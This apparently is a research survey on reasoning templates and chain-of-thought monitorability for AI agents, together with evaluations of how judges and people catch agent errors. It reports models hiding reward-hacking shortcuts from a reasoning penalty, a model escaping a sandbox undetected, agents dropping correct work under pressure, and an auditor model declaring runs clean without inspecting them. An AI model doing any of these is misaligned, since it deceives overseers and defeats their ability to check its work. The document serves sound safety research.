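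A format can force an omission by leaving no place for the information. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave agents two conflicting instructions with equal authority. For example, a stored memory of the user's setup gave one server address for deploying an application, and the developer's written procedure gave another. When the agents acted through a tool call, they wrote no accompanying text in 98.8% of runs. The call had a place for the chosen address but nowhere to report the conflict. A template with a field for conflicting instructions would provide one, though Pandey didn't test such a template.

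Such a field would still miss some causes of an agent's choice. In conflicts over facts and procedures, all three models followed the developer's procedure more often when it appeared closer to the task in the prompt. An agent might report that two instructions conflicted and give a sensible reason for its choice without mentioning that the order of the text had made the difference.

### Recording an assessment before advice arrives

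The medical audit suggests that a template can partly remedy this by requiring the agent to record an assessment before it reads any advice or complaint. Opus's second rationale looks like an independent reading of the scan, but an auditor who also has the first one can see that the agent changed its mind, with only the radiologist's claim in between.

Bui developed a method like this to stop agents from abandoning correct work. Before reading the user's reply, the agent lists its main claims, its confidence in each, and the checks that support them. It then follows a rule for responding. If it was confident and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it checks the reported problem. If the user points to a specific fault in a claim the agent had already marked as doubtful, it fixes the claim.

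In one test, five Gemini models received complaints about finished reports and calculations. The complaint was mistaken for 75 drafts and correct for 25.

| When the agent recorded its claims | Good drafts it spoiled | Flawed drafts it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| After reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

The last two rows used the same form and rule, so the timing explains most of the improvement. An assessment an agent writes after reading a complaint already reflects the complaint. But recording a view early isn't enough to make an agent keep it. In a separate test on code, Bui found that showing models their earlier record without the rule did not protect correct work. The agents in the medical audit had also committed to an answer, but most gave it up after the radiologist's claim.

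Bui measured whether agents gave in but not whether they disclosed why. Keeping both versions of the assessment helps with auditing. In the refund case, the software could first give the agent only the order record, the policy and the date of the request. The agent would write that 39 days have passed and that the customer isn't eligible, and the software would store this assessment. The agent would then read the customer's message and write a second one. If "not eligible" became "a goodwill exception is reasonable", a program could flag the change, and a reviewer could check whether the message contained a new fact, such as a late delivery, or only anger.

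This works only for influences the software can withhold. A bank could remove the sentence about religion from a loan application, but Arcuschin and colleagues also found effects from names alone. An early record cannot isolate a preference the model learned in training, or the effect of the order in which it reads its instructions.

The record also needs protection from the agent. In Bui's long runs, models often skipped writing it, and in coding sessions they sometimes copied a user's earlier mistaken complaint into a later record as verified fact. Software should therefore require the first assessment and prevent later changes to it. Early commitment can also do harm. On financial questions, some of the smaller models kept their wrong initial calculations after a helpful hint. A program that flags every reversal will also flag the good ones, such as agents' fixes to 23 flawed drafts after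 a valid complaint.

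## Templates for models that reason before they answer

Storing an agent's first assessment before it reads a complaint works only if the software can record the first thing the model writes. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its visible answer, so it may have already assessed the case by the time it fills in a template. A developer can put the template in the answer, where it follows the reasoning, or in the chain of thought, where it shapes the reasoning. Most of the evidence on how these models behave concerns free-form reasoning, and much of it comes from training experiments or tests with unusual instructions, so applying it to templates takes some inference.

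### A template in the answer

Suppose a reasoning model handles the kettle refund and writes this before it fills in any field (the text is invented):

> The customer bought it on 2 March and asked on 10 April, which is 39 days later and too late. But this customer is furious and may leave a bad review. Paying would end it. I need a reason for the assessment, and goodwill sounds acceptable.

The completed template then looks just like the one from the faulty run with an unrecorded cause. The assessment field still comes before the decision field, but this order no longer guarantees much, because the model chose to pay before it wrote either. The fields summarize that decision but omit a cause that appears in the chain of thought.

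An auditor who has both texts can compare them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can catch misbehavior far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it flags by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad runs and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The paper also found that asking the model a follow-up question and reading the reasoning it writes before replying improves monitoring.

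When the template is in the answer, the model can reason freely first, which protected accuracy in the format experiments, and constrained decoding can enforce the fields without affecting the reasoning. Programs can still check a purchase date against the order record, because the check doesn't depend on where the model writes the date. However, the template gives weaker evidence of why the agent acted. An edit test is also harder to interpret, because a model that ignores an edited field may be faithfully following the unedited chain of thought above it.

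Many companies have no other option, because the model service they use hides the raw chain of thought. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes how OpenAI protects this text so that competitors can't train their own models on it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Software also scans tool call inputs for leaked reasoning. An ordinary assessment field probably wouldn't trigger this filter, but a field that asked the agent to copy out its full reasoning might.

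The service also discards reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, so a customer can't change one step and keep the reasoning that followed. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an agent goes off course. With such a service, OpenAI could read a template in the chain of thought, but the shop whose money the agent is spending couldn't.

### Whether a model can follow a template in its reasoning

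A template in the chain of thought is more likely to affect the decision, because the model fills it in while still working on the case. But this requires the model to follow instructions about its own reasoning, and reasoning models have been surprisingly bad at that.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) measured how well models can control their chains of thought. Its test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software bug, with one instruction about the chain of thought. The model might have to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, write only in lowercase, or add a given word to each sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply, so a model told to write in lowercase fails if it does so only in its final answer.

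The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so the low scores didn't come from misunderstanding the task. Larger models scored somewhat higher, and longer reasoning lowered scores, all else equal. Telling the models they were being monitored raised scores slightly. The researchers also used an automatic search to find prompts that improved compliance, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

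OpenAI welcomes these low rates because monitors depend on models being unable to disguise their reasoning. A model that can't keep a word out of its chain of thought when a user asks may also be unable to hide a bad intention there. OpenAI acknowledges that this argument is indirect. The test measures obedience to harmless requests, whereas the danger is a model that conceals a goal of its own. The researchers also don't know why the rates are low or whether they will stay low.

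A template in the chain of thought may be much easier to follow than these low rates suggest, since none of the instructions that OpenAI describes is a template. An instruction about every sentence gives the model a chance to fail in every sentence. If a model complied in 95% of sentences, independently, and one lapse counted as failure, a chain of 50 sentences would pass only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of the time. A template with three fields needs only three headings in the right order. A developer who runs an open-weight model can also enforce the headings with constrained decoding.

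A harder problem is that following a template and hiding something both require control over the written reasoning. A model that reliably fills in an observation, an assessment and a decision while it thinks may also be better at leaving the customer's anger out of the assessment. A model could still have one ability without the other, since OpenAI found that models control some features of their reasoning better than others. Testing the same models on keeping to a template and on omitting a named topic would show how closely the two abilities are related.

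Control over the chain of thought also varies between developers. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) says that Google's Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's. He adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control, higher than that of any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this at its release because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. Developers should therefore measure compliance on the model they plan to use.

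Training can strengthen or weaken the ability. In the March study, one small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase control.

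These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics mostly rewards right answers, so it gives a model little practice at following instructions about how to reason, but other training might give it more. If models do gain more control over their chains of thought, newer ones should follow templates there more reliably, but what they write in those templates will be weaker evidence of what they were doing.

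### Penalizing what a model writes

Developers could try to improve an agent's reasoning by grading it. For example, a shop training a refund agent might subtract points whenever the agent's written assessment treats a customer's anger as a reason to pay. The agent can avoid the penalty by ignoring the anger, or by still paying customers because they are angry and leaving the anger out of the assessment. Both earn the same score, so the penalty doesn't favor the honest solution.

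*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case where something similar happened by accident, as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

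According to a passage Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, and a rough calculation shows how they fit together. Assume that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, and start with 100:

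| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The use of suspicious words fell much more, which suggests that the model often still mentioned shortcuts, but more briefly or in other words. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

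Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to take more shortcuts without the penalty. The run was also small and not part of a production model, so the exact figures may not recur elsewhere.

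OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some of its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. After investigating, it concluded that this probably hadn't affected the models' monitorability much. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

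### Rewarding a layout

In principle, training a model to use a template is different from penalizing what it writes. The training might reward each chain of thought that contains an observation, an assessment and a decision in that order. The reward would be the same whether or not the assessment mentions the customer's anger, so the model would have no incentive to leave it out. Google's result therefore doesn't show that training a model to use a template makes it hide things.

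It does show what could go wrong if the reward extended to the contents of the fields, which can easily happen. A developer who finds that the model fills its fields with empty phrases will want to reward good assessments, and someone then has to define "good". If a good assessment is one that supports the decision under the shop's policy, the model can raise its score by making better decisions or by writing better excuses for bad ones. A reward for short fields could have a similar effect, because a stray remark about the customer makes the field longer without raising the score.

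OpenAI found that some reinforcement learning makes models better at controlling their reasoning in general, so even a reward for layout alone might do this. Researchers don't seem to have tested it. A simple experiment would train one copy of a model to use a template and leave another unchanged, then compare how often each mentioned planted influences and how well each could omit a topic on request.

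Putting the template in the answer and grading it only there seems like a way around the problem, because the grader never sees the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can still affect the reasoning, in two ways:

1. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too.
2. Reasoning that looks safe tends to lead to answers that look safe, so when training rewards the answer, it also strengthens the reasoning that came before.

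In the refund case, grading the template's assessment could teach the agent to stop mentioning anger in its ungraded chain of thought as well. The paper tests one mitigation for each mechanism, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. A developer who grades template fields in the answer should at least check whether the chain of thought changes.

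Opinions differ on whether developers should always leave a model's reasoning alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organizations, says monitorability may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats monitorability as worth protecting but allows that other considerations may outweigh it. For example, the brief accepts that rewarding a model for sound individual steps could make the model safer, and that this might turn out to be the right approach even if it makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

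### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to train the reasoning that had the opposite effect from Google's penalty. The method rewards chains of thought that are informative about the model's own output. The reward needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one, and it needs no labels for good and bad behavior.

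The measure of informativeness is mutual information. For written reasoning *R* and a decision *D*, it is

> I(R; D) = H(D) − H(D | R)

where *H(D)* is the uncertainty about the decision before reading the reasoning and *H(D | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose a shop's agent pays half of all requests, so the uncertainty about each decision is one bit. If the assessment always reads "I have reviewed this request under the policy", it tells a reader nothing about the decision, and the mutual information is zero. If the assessment reads "within 30 days" before every refund and "more than 30 days" before every refusal, the reader can predict each decision, and the mutual information is one bit.

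Bakker and Anwar first tried the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had changed after training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such degradation, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the chain of thought and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

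So training pressure on the reasoning isn't harmful in itself. Google's penalty discouraged certain statements, while this reward encourages any statement that helps a reader predict the output, even an incriminating one. The same reward might work for templates, since a template filled with stock phrases would score badly, but Bakker and Anwar tested it on free-form reasoning.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proves that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. For example, if the refund agent writes "a goodwill exception is reasonable" before every late refund and never before a refusal, the phrase predicts the payment perfectly but doesn't reveal that only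 furious customers get the exception. Mutual information is also symmetric, so a reason that the model made up to fit its decision can score as well as one that led to it. Bakker and Anwar found that the reasoning became more relevant to the answer, which is some evidence that their training did more than improve the match.

### Models that need less written reasoning

A template in either place records only what the model writes, and newer models can do more without writing anything. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked this in the models it tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

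凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, gives the main figures. The researchers had models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model they had tested before could solve problems rated above about six minutes.

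OpenAI's November study suggests why this ability is growing. The ability improves when the base model has lower perplexity (it predicts text better) and with some changes of architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. Since developers try to lower perplexity anyway, the ability will probably keep growing unless they change course. GPT-6 Astra's own documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

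This matters for templates because models seem to rely less on written steps when they can solve a problem without them, as the experiments with corrupted reasoning showed for easy problems. Stronger models can solve more problems this way. A developer who has used an edit test to show that the fields drive one model's decisions should therefore repeat the test after switching models.

The Institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, which is close to what CoT-Control measures. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to omit content, these tests don't show how often they do so without being told to. Templates are far shorter, so an auditor who sees only the template can't count much on the model struggling to keep something out.

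The log of tool calls is a partial safeguard, because a model can't change it just by writing different reasons. In another of the Institute's tests, though, a monitor that read models' actions but not their reasoning missed some escapes from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

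The sandbox result doesn't apply to a refund agent that miscounts the days, because that agent isn't trying to evade anyone. But when an agent works around a monitor, reviewers may not be able to tell what it was trying to do from a log that leaves out its reasoning.

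## How reviewers use structured records to find errors

A trace helps only if a reviewer reads it and notices the mistake. Researchers have tested LLM judges and people as reviewers, mostly on traces from agents that reason in free text, and often with planted errors. No study seems to have tested either on traces from agents that fill in a reasoning template.

### Naming the faulty step

Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused a failure, or the agent responsible when several work together. It is harder than noticing that a run failed. The shop's accounts show that a late refund went out, but a developer who wants to prevent the next one needs to know whether the agent misread the date, drew the wrong conclusion from it, or ignored its own decision.

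In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested how well judges find the faulty step in an agent's run and whether the tests researchers use to measure this are sound. They mainly used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps and one error, which the benchmark's creators planted by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at a single step and then letting the run continue. The judge reads the whole run and names the faulty step.

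In one run, the agent had to put a cellphone on a desk but had found only a CD. It wrote that a cellphone was "functionally the same kind of small handheld media device" and picked up the CD. A reader can reject this invalid step without looking at the rest of the run. In another run, the agent was looking for a book and wrote at step 8 that "the book has been accounted for". To catch this false entry, the judge has to compare it with earlier steps, such as step 7, where the agent noted that the book wasn't in the drawer.

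| Steps correctly named | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent's reasoning | 58.8% | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| Without it | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.6% |

Random guessing would find about 3% of the planted errors. The judges scored 42 to 46 points lower when the reasoning was removed. Many of the planted errors were themselves pieces of reasoning, like the claim about the CD, so removing the text also removed much of what the judges were supposed to find. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that written reasoning helps reviewers find mistakes that show up in the agent's actions, such as an action mismatch.

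In 87 of the 128 cases where GPT-4.1 identified the wrong step, it chose one that came after the actual error, typically by eight steps. A developer who relied on those answers might fix a consequence of the error and leave the cause in place.

The judges did worst when the reasoning at the faulty step explicitly mentioned repetition, even though this seemed to identify the problem. This happened in 53 runs, including one with the text "Repetitive loop: repeating 'go to drawer 1' 3 times". GPT-4.1 found 8 of these errors, compared with 175 of the other 257 that came with reasoning. One possible reason is that a loop covers several steps and the benchmark accepts only one of them. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their scoring marks a judge wrong if it blames a different step that is also at fault.

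### Clues that give a planted error away

Xu and Gao then trained a simple program to recognize faulty steps by their words. The program scores each step separately, without access to the task or the rest of the run, and picks the step with the highest score. On tasks that weren't in its training data, it found all 311 errors.

This program can't compare step 8 with step 7, so it can't have detected that the book was missing. It relied on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". An even simpler rule, picking the last step with any written reasoning, worked almost as well. Planting an error in ALFAgent happened to stop the written reasoning afterward, so this rule picked the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. A judge could therefore get a near-perfect score on this test without checking any step for errors.

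The three judges don't seem to have used these clues. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0, and none of their 361 correct answers moved to the new last step. Rewording the faulty step barely changed their scores. Judges trained on the benchmark's own answers scored 99.7% to 100% on the original runs but lost between 31 and 99 points once the later steps contained reasoning. Much of what they had learned was to find where the text stopped, yet they would have looked far better than GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard.

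The word program may also have succeeded because some planted errors are plain enough for a careful reader to spot from the faulty step alone, as with the CD. Xu and Gao can't tell how much of its success came from this and how much came from traces left by planting the errors.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. Each method reads a run turn by turn and has to name the first faulty turn.

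| Faulty turns correctly named | Word program | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural failures (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All failures (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are identical only because about two-thirds of the failures were planted. A shop's agent makes natural mistakes, so the second row matters most to the shop, and GPT-4.1 does much better there.

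Some of the gap may come from the type of task, because all the coding failures in this test were planted, while most of the failures by agents using tools were natural. Natural failures can also have patterns that give away the faulty turn. In a separate set of 320 natural failures, a program given only each turn's role, position, length and a few format markers picked the faulty turn from the whole run 63.1% of the time.

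Templates could make this problem worse for researchers. A template's fields look much alike from case to case, so if an experimenter has a model rewrite one field to plant a false date, the rewrite may stand out by its length or wording. A judge could then find it without opening the order record. It would help to check before the experiment whether a program that reads one field at a time can find the errors.

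The choice of score also affects how good a reviewer looks. On a third benchmark, where judges name the faulty agents in a conversation, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent and so saves nobody any work. Their F1 scores were nearly the same, at 50.0% for GPT-4.1 and 49.2% for the rule. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, while the rule did so in only 1.5%.

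### Reading a trace in pieces

Judges might do better if they read less at a time. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, using a framework they had built at the company Deepchecks. The framework splits a trace into spans, each a single model or tool call, and has GPT-5.4 assess every span against fixed criteria. They compared it with GPT-5.4 reading the whole trace at once, on 148 traces in which annotators had marked 841 errors.

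On research tasks, 82% of the spans the framework flagged contained a marked error, compared with 29% for the single reading. On programming tasks, which have much longer traces, the figures were 86% and 7%.

These percentages measure how many of the judge's flags were right, so a judge that flagged one obvious mistake and missed five others would score 100%. The framework's advantage was smaller on F1, which penalizes missed errors and here compares the types of error the judge reported with the marked ones. F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.55 on research tasks and from 0.50 to 0.70 on programming. The framework also uses several model calls per span and can show the judge neighboring spans, so splitting the trace may not account for the whole gain.

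A template divides an agent's reasoning into pieces, which should make this kind of review easier to set up. But some mistakes are visible only across the whole run. In one of Madvil and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find two figures in a video, failed, and made them up. Checks on single spans caught a malformed tool call and the invented figures. Only checks on the whole trace caught that the agent had never retrieved any relevant evidence and had failed to adapt after repeated errors. A judge that reads one field at a time would probably need a second pass over the whole trace.

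### A template for the reviewer's report

Reviewers write reports, and those can have fixed fields too. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated companies in which several agents share the work. In one simulation, support, retention and billing agents each give a customer credit within their own limits but together exceed the company's cap. An auditor, which is also a language model, reads the trace and fills in five fields for every failure it finds:

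1. **Boundary:** the point between agents where a company rule failed.
2. **Path:** how the problem spread from the first sign of trouble.
3. **Violation:** the rule that the agents broke, and the effect.
4. **Evidence:** the steps that support the finding, with exact quotes.
5. **Repair:** what the company should change.

In one case, a finance manager said in a meeting that they personally leaned toward an 18% discount, which the pricing committee hadn't approved. A later summary left out that this was only the manager's opinion, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved. The completed report links these steps, so a reader can see where the opinion turned into an approval.

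Software checks that the report has the right fields and that each cited step exists and contains the quote. Ma and colleagues separately assess whether the steps support the finding.

Four models audited 100 traces, 44 of which contained a failure that the simulation was designed to provoke. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also audited the same traces with a short prompt that asked for free text.

| Auditor | Report | Valid reports | Planted failures flagged | Findings with traceable evidence |
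|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Free text | not applicable | 43 of 44 | 42 of 87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Template | 100 | 44 of 44 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Template | 100 | 44 of 44 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Template | 100 | 41 of 44 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Template | 97 | 18 of 44 | 21 of 28 |

The template didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol detect more of the planted failures. The model's free-text reports flagged all 44. The table shows 43 only because the program that extracted the findings didn't recognize one unusual heading.

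The template made the reports much easier to check. Of the 100 free-text reports, 20 had no decision section that software could recognize, and 55 gave no step identifiers. Each finding quoted the trace as evidence about 11 times on average, but a reader would often have had to search the trace to verify a quote.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the template because the auditors that used it also had special tools for inspecting the trace, and software checked their reports before they submitted them. The free-text auditor had neither. Some of the increase from 42 to 80 traceable findings therefore comes from enforcement, not from the template's fields.

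It's also unclear which kind of report raised more false alarms. Of the 56 traces without a planted failure, GPT-5.6 Sol reported problems in 42 with free text and in 33 with the template. Many of these problems may be real, because the simulated agents also made unplanned mistakes. In one trace, an assistant told an employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's move to another team, when HR had sent only a fragment of data.

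### Complete forms and skipped inspections

Grok 4.20 returned 97 valid reports out of 100, so a manager who looked only at the forms would have seen little difference between it and the other auditors. But it flagged only 18 of the 44 planted failures. Its tool log shows that it missed the rest because it sent commands to inspect the records, waited less than a second, and declared the run clean before the output arrived.

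A check on the form can't detect this, because a report is valid as long as the auditor fills in the fields correctly. Clean verdicts pass especially easily, because the citation check applies to the evidence for each finding, and a report with no findings has no evidence to check.

A company could close part of this gap by not letting the auditor clear a run until it lists the records it opened. Software could then compare the list with the auditor's tool log and check whether each result arrived before the verdict. Ma and colleagues didn't test such a rule. Even then, an auditor could open every record and still overlook the mistake, so the company would also have to test the auditor on runs with known failures, which is how Grok's poor detection was discovered. For example, a shop could slip a few late refunds into the review queue and count how many the auditor catches.

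The study ran each auditor once per trace, and Grok's short waits may reflect how it handled these tools. Grok's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it audits in general, but the example shows that a reviewer can complete a form without doing the inspection.

### People checking steps in different layouts

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find errors more easily when the same reasoning appears in a clearer layout. In the study, 125 undergraduates checked solutions to grade-school math problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four layouts and had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

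| Layout | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three structured layouts beat plain text on accuracy and on finding the faulty step by statistically significant margins, but no pair of layouts differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, location and time, presumably a copying error, so the pairwise comparisons are more reliable.

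A more serious weakness of the accuracy column is that nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked everything "incorrect" without reading would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. The study can't show whether a layout leads people to reject good work, and it provides little evidence about misplaced trust, because most of the solutions didn't deserve trust. The share of faulty steps found is better evidence, since guessing wouldn't raise it much.

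This is probably the closest research has come to testing how named steps affect a human reader. However, the structured layouts also added colors, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving between steps, so the structure alone may not explain the improvement. The students could also see the original problem. The equivalent in the refund case would be showing the order record next to the template, which would help reviewers catch false entries as well as invalid steps.

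### People checking agents' work

Agents' traces are longer than mathematics solutions, and the evidence is scattered across websites and files. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary screen, which lists each action along with summaries and screenshots. Many found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant used the agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the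 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study tried three shorter summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a text with links to the evidence, and a checklist with a tick for each requirement the agent had met and a list of its assumptions. For each layout, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

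| Layout | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 294 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 542 s |

Each layout had different tasks, so some of the difference between layouts may come from task difficulty. Reviewers using the checklist also took the longest and returned to the full trace most often, and this extra reading may have helped as much as the checklist did.

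Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps without carrying out each step properly. The flowchart, which emphasized the sequence most, had the lowest score. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue to a problem. No layout can show a conflict that the agent left out of its account, as the medical agents did in their rationales.

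For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants used both this screen and the original one to judge answers, half of which were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published averages.

| | Original screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
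| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new screen didn't help participants catch more wrong answers; they missed 11 on each screen. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected on the original screen. They caught errors faster on the new screen, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few missed errors, the size of that increase is very uncertain.

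The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had mistakenly reported meeting it. A reasoning template could mislead a reviewer in the same way. If a screen showed a tick beside "Within 30 days" in the kettle run with the false date, the reviewer would have less reason to open the order record than if the screen showed nothing.

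The list of assumptions seems more promising. Participants praised it, and two used it to find errors. A template field for anything the agent estimated or couldn't find might have drawn attention to the youth price, if the agent had filled it in honestly.

Other studies report larger benefits from better layouts, but they measure how well people understand an agent's run, not whether they catch its errors. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. Their accuracy rose from 80% with a standard dashboard to 93% with a new interface, and they answered faster. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also found that people were faster and more accurate with a structured view of a coding agent's trace than with ordinary logs. Understanding what an agent did is useful, especially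 to a developer looking for the cause of a known failure. But the participants who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable had often understood the process well enough.

Yan and colleagues also interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users wanted to see how the agent had broken down the task and which tools it had used, but they distrusted its summaries when these came without evidence they could verify. A screen that shows such users a template should therefore put the date from the order record next to the date the agent wrote.

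Reviewers at work will probably be less thorough than the participants in these experiments, who knew their job was to look for mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight of agents as spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. Time is an obvious reason. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study took an average of 221 seconds per answer with the new screen. At that rate, checking 500 refunds would take one person about 31 hours. A shop with that many refunds would have to use programs, such as one that rechecks the day count, to select which traces a person reads.
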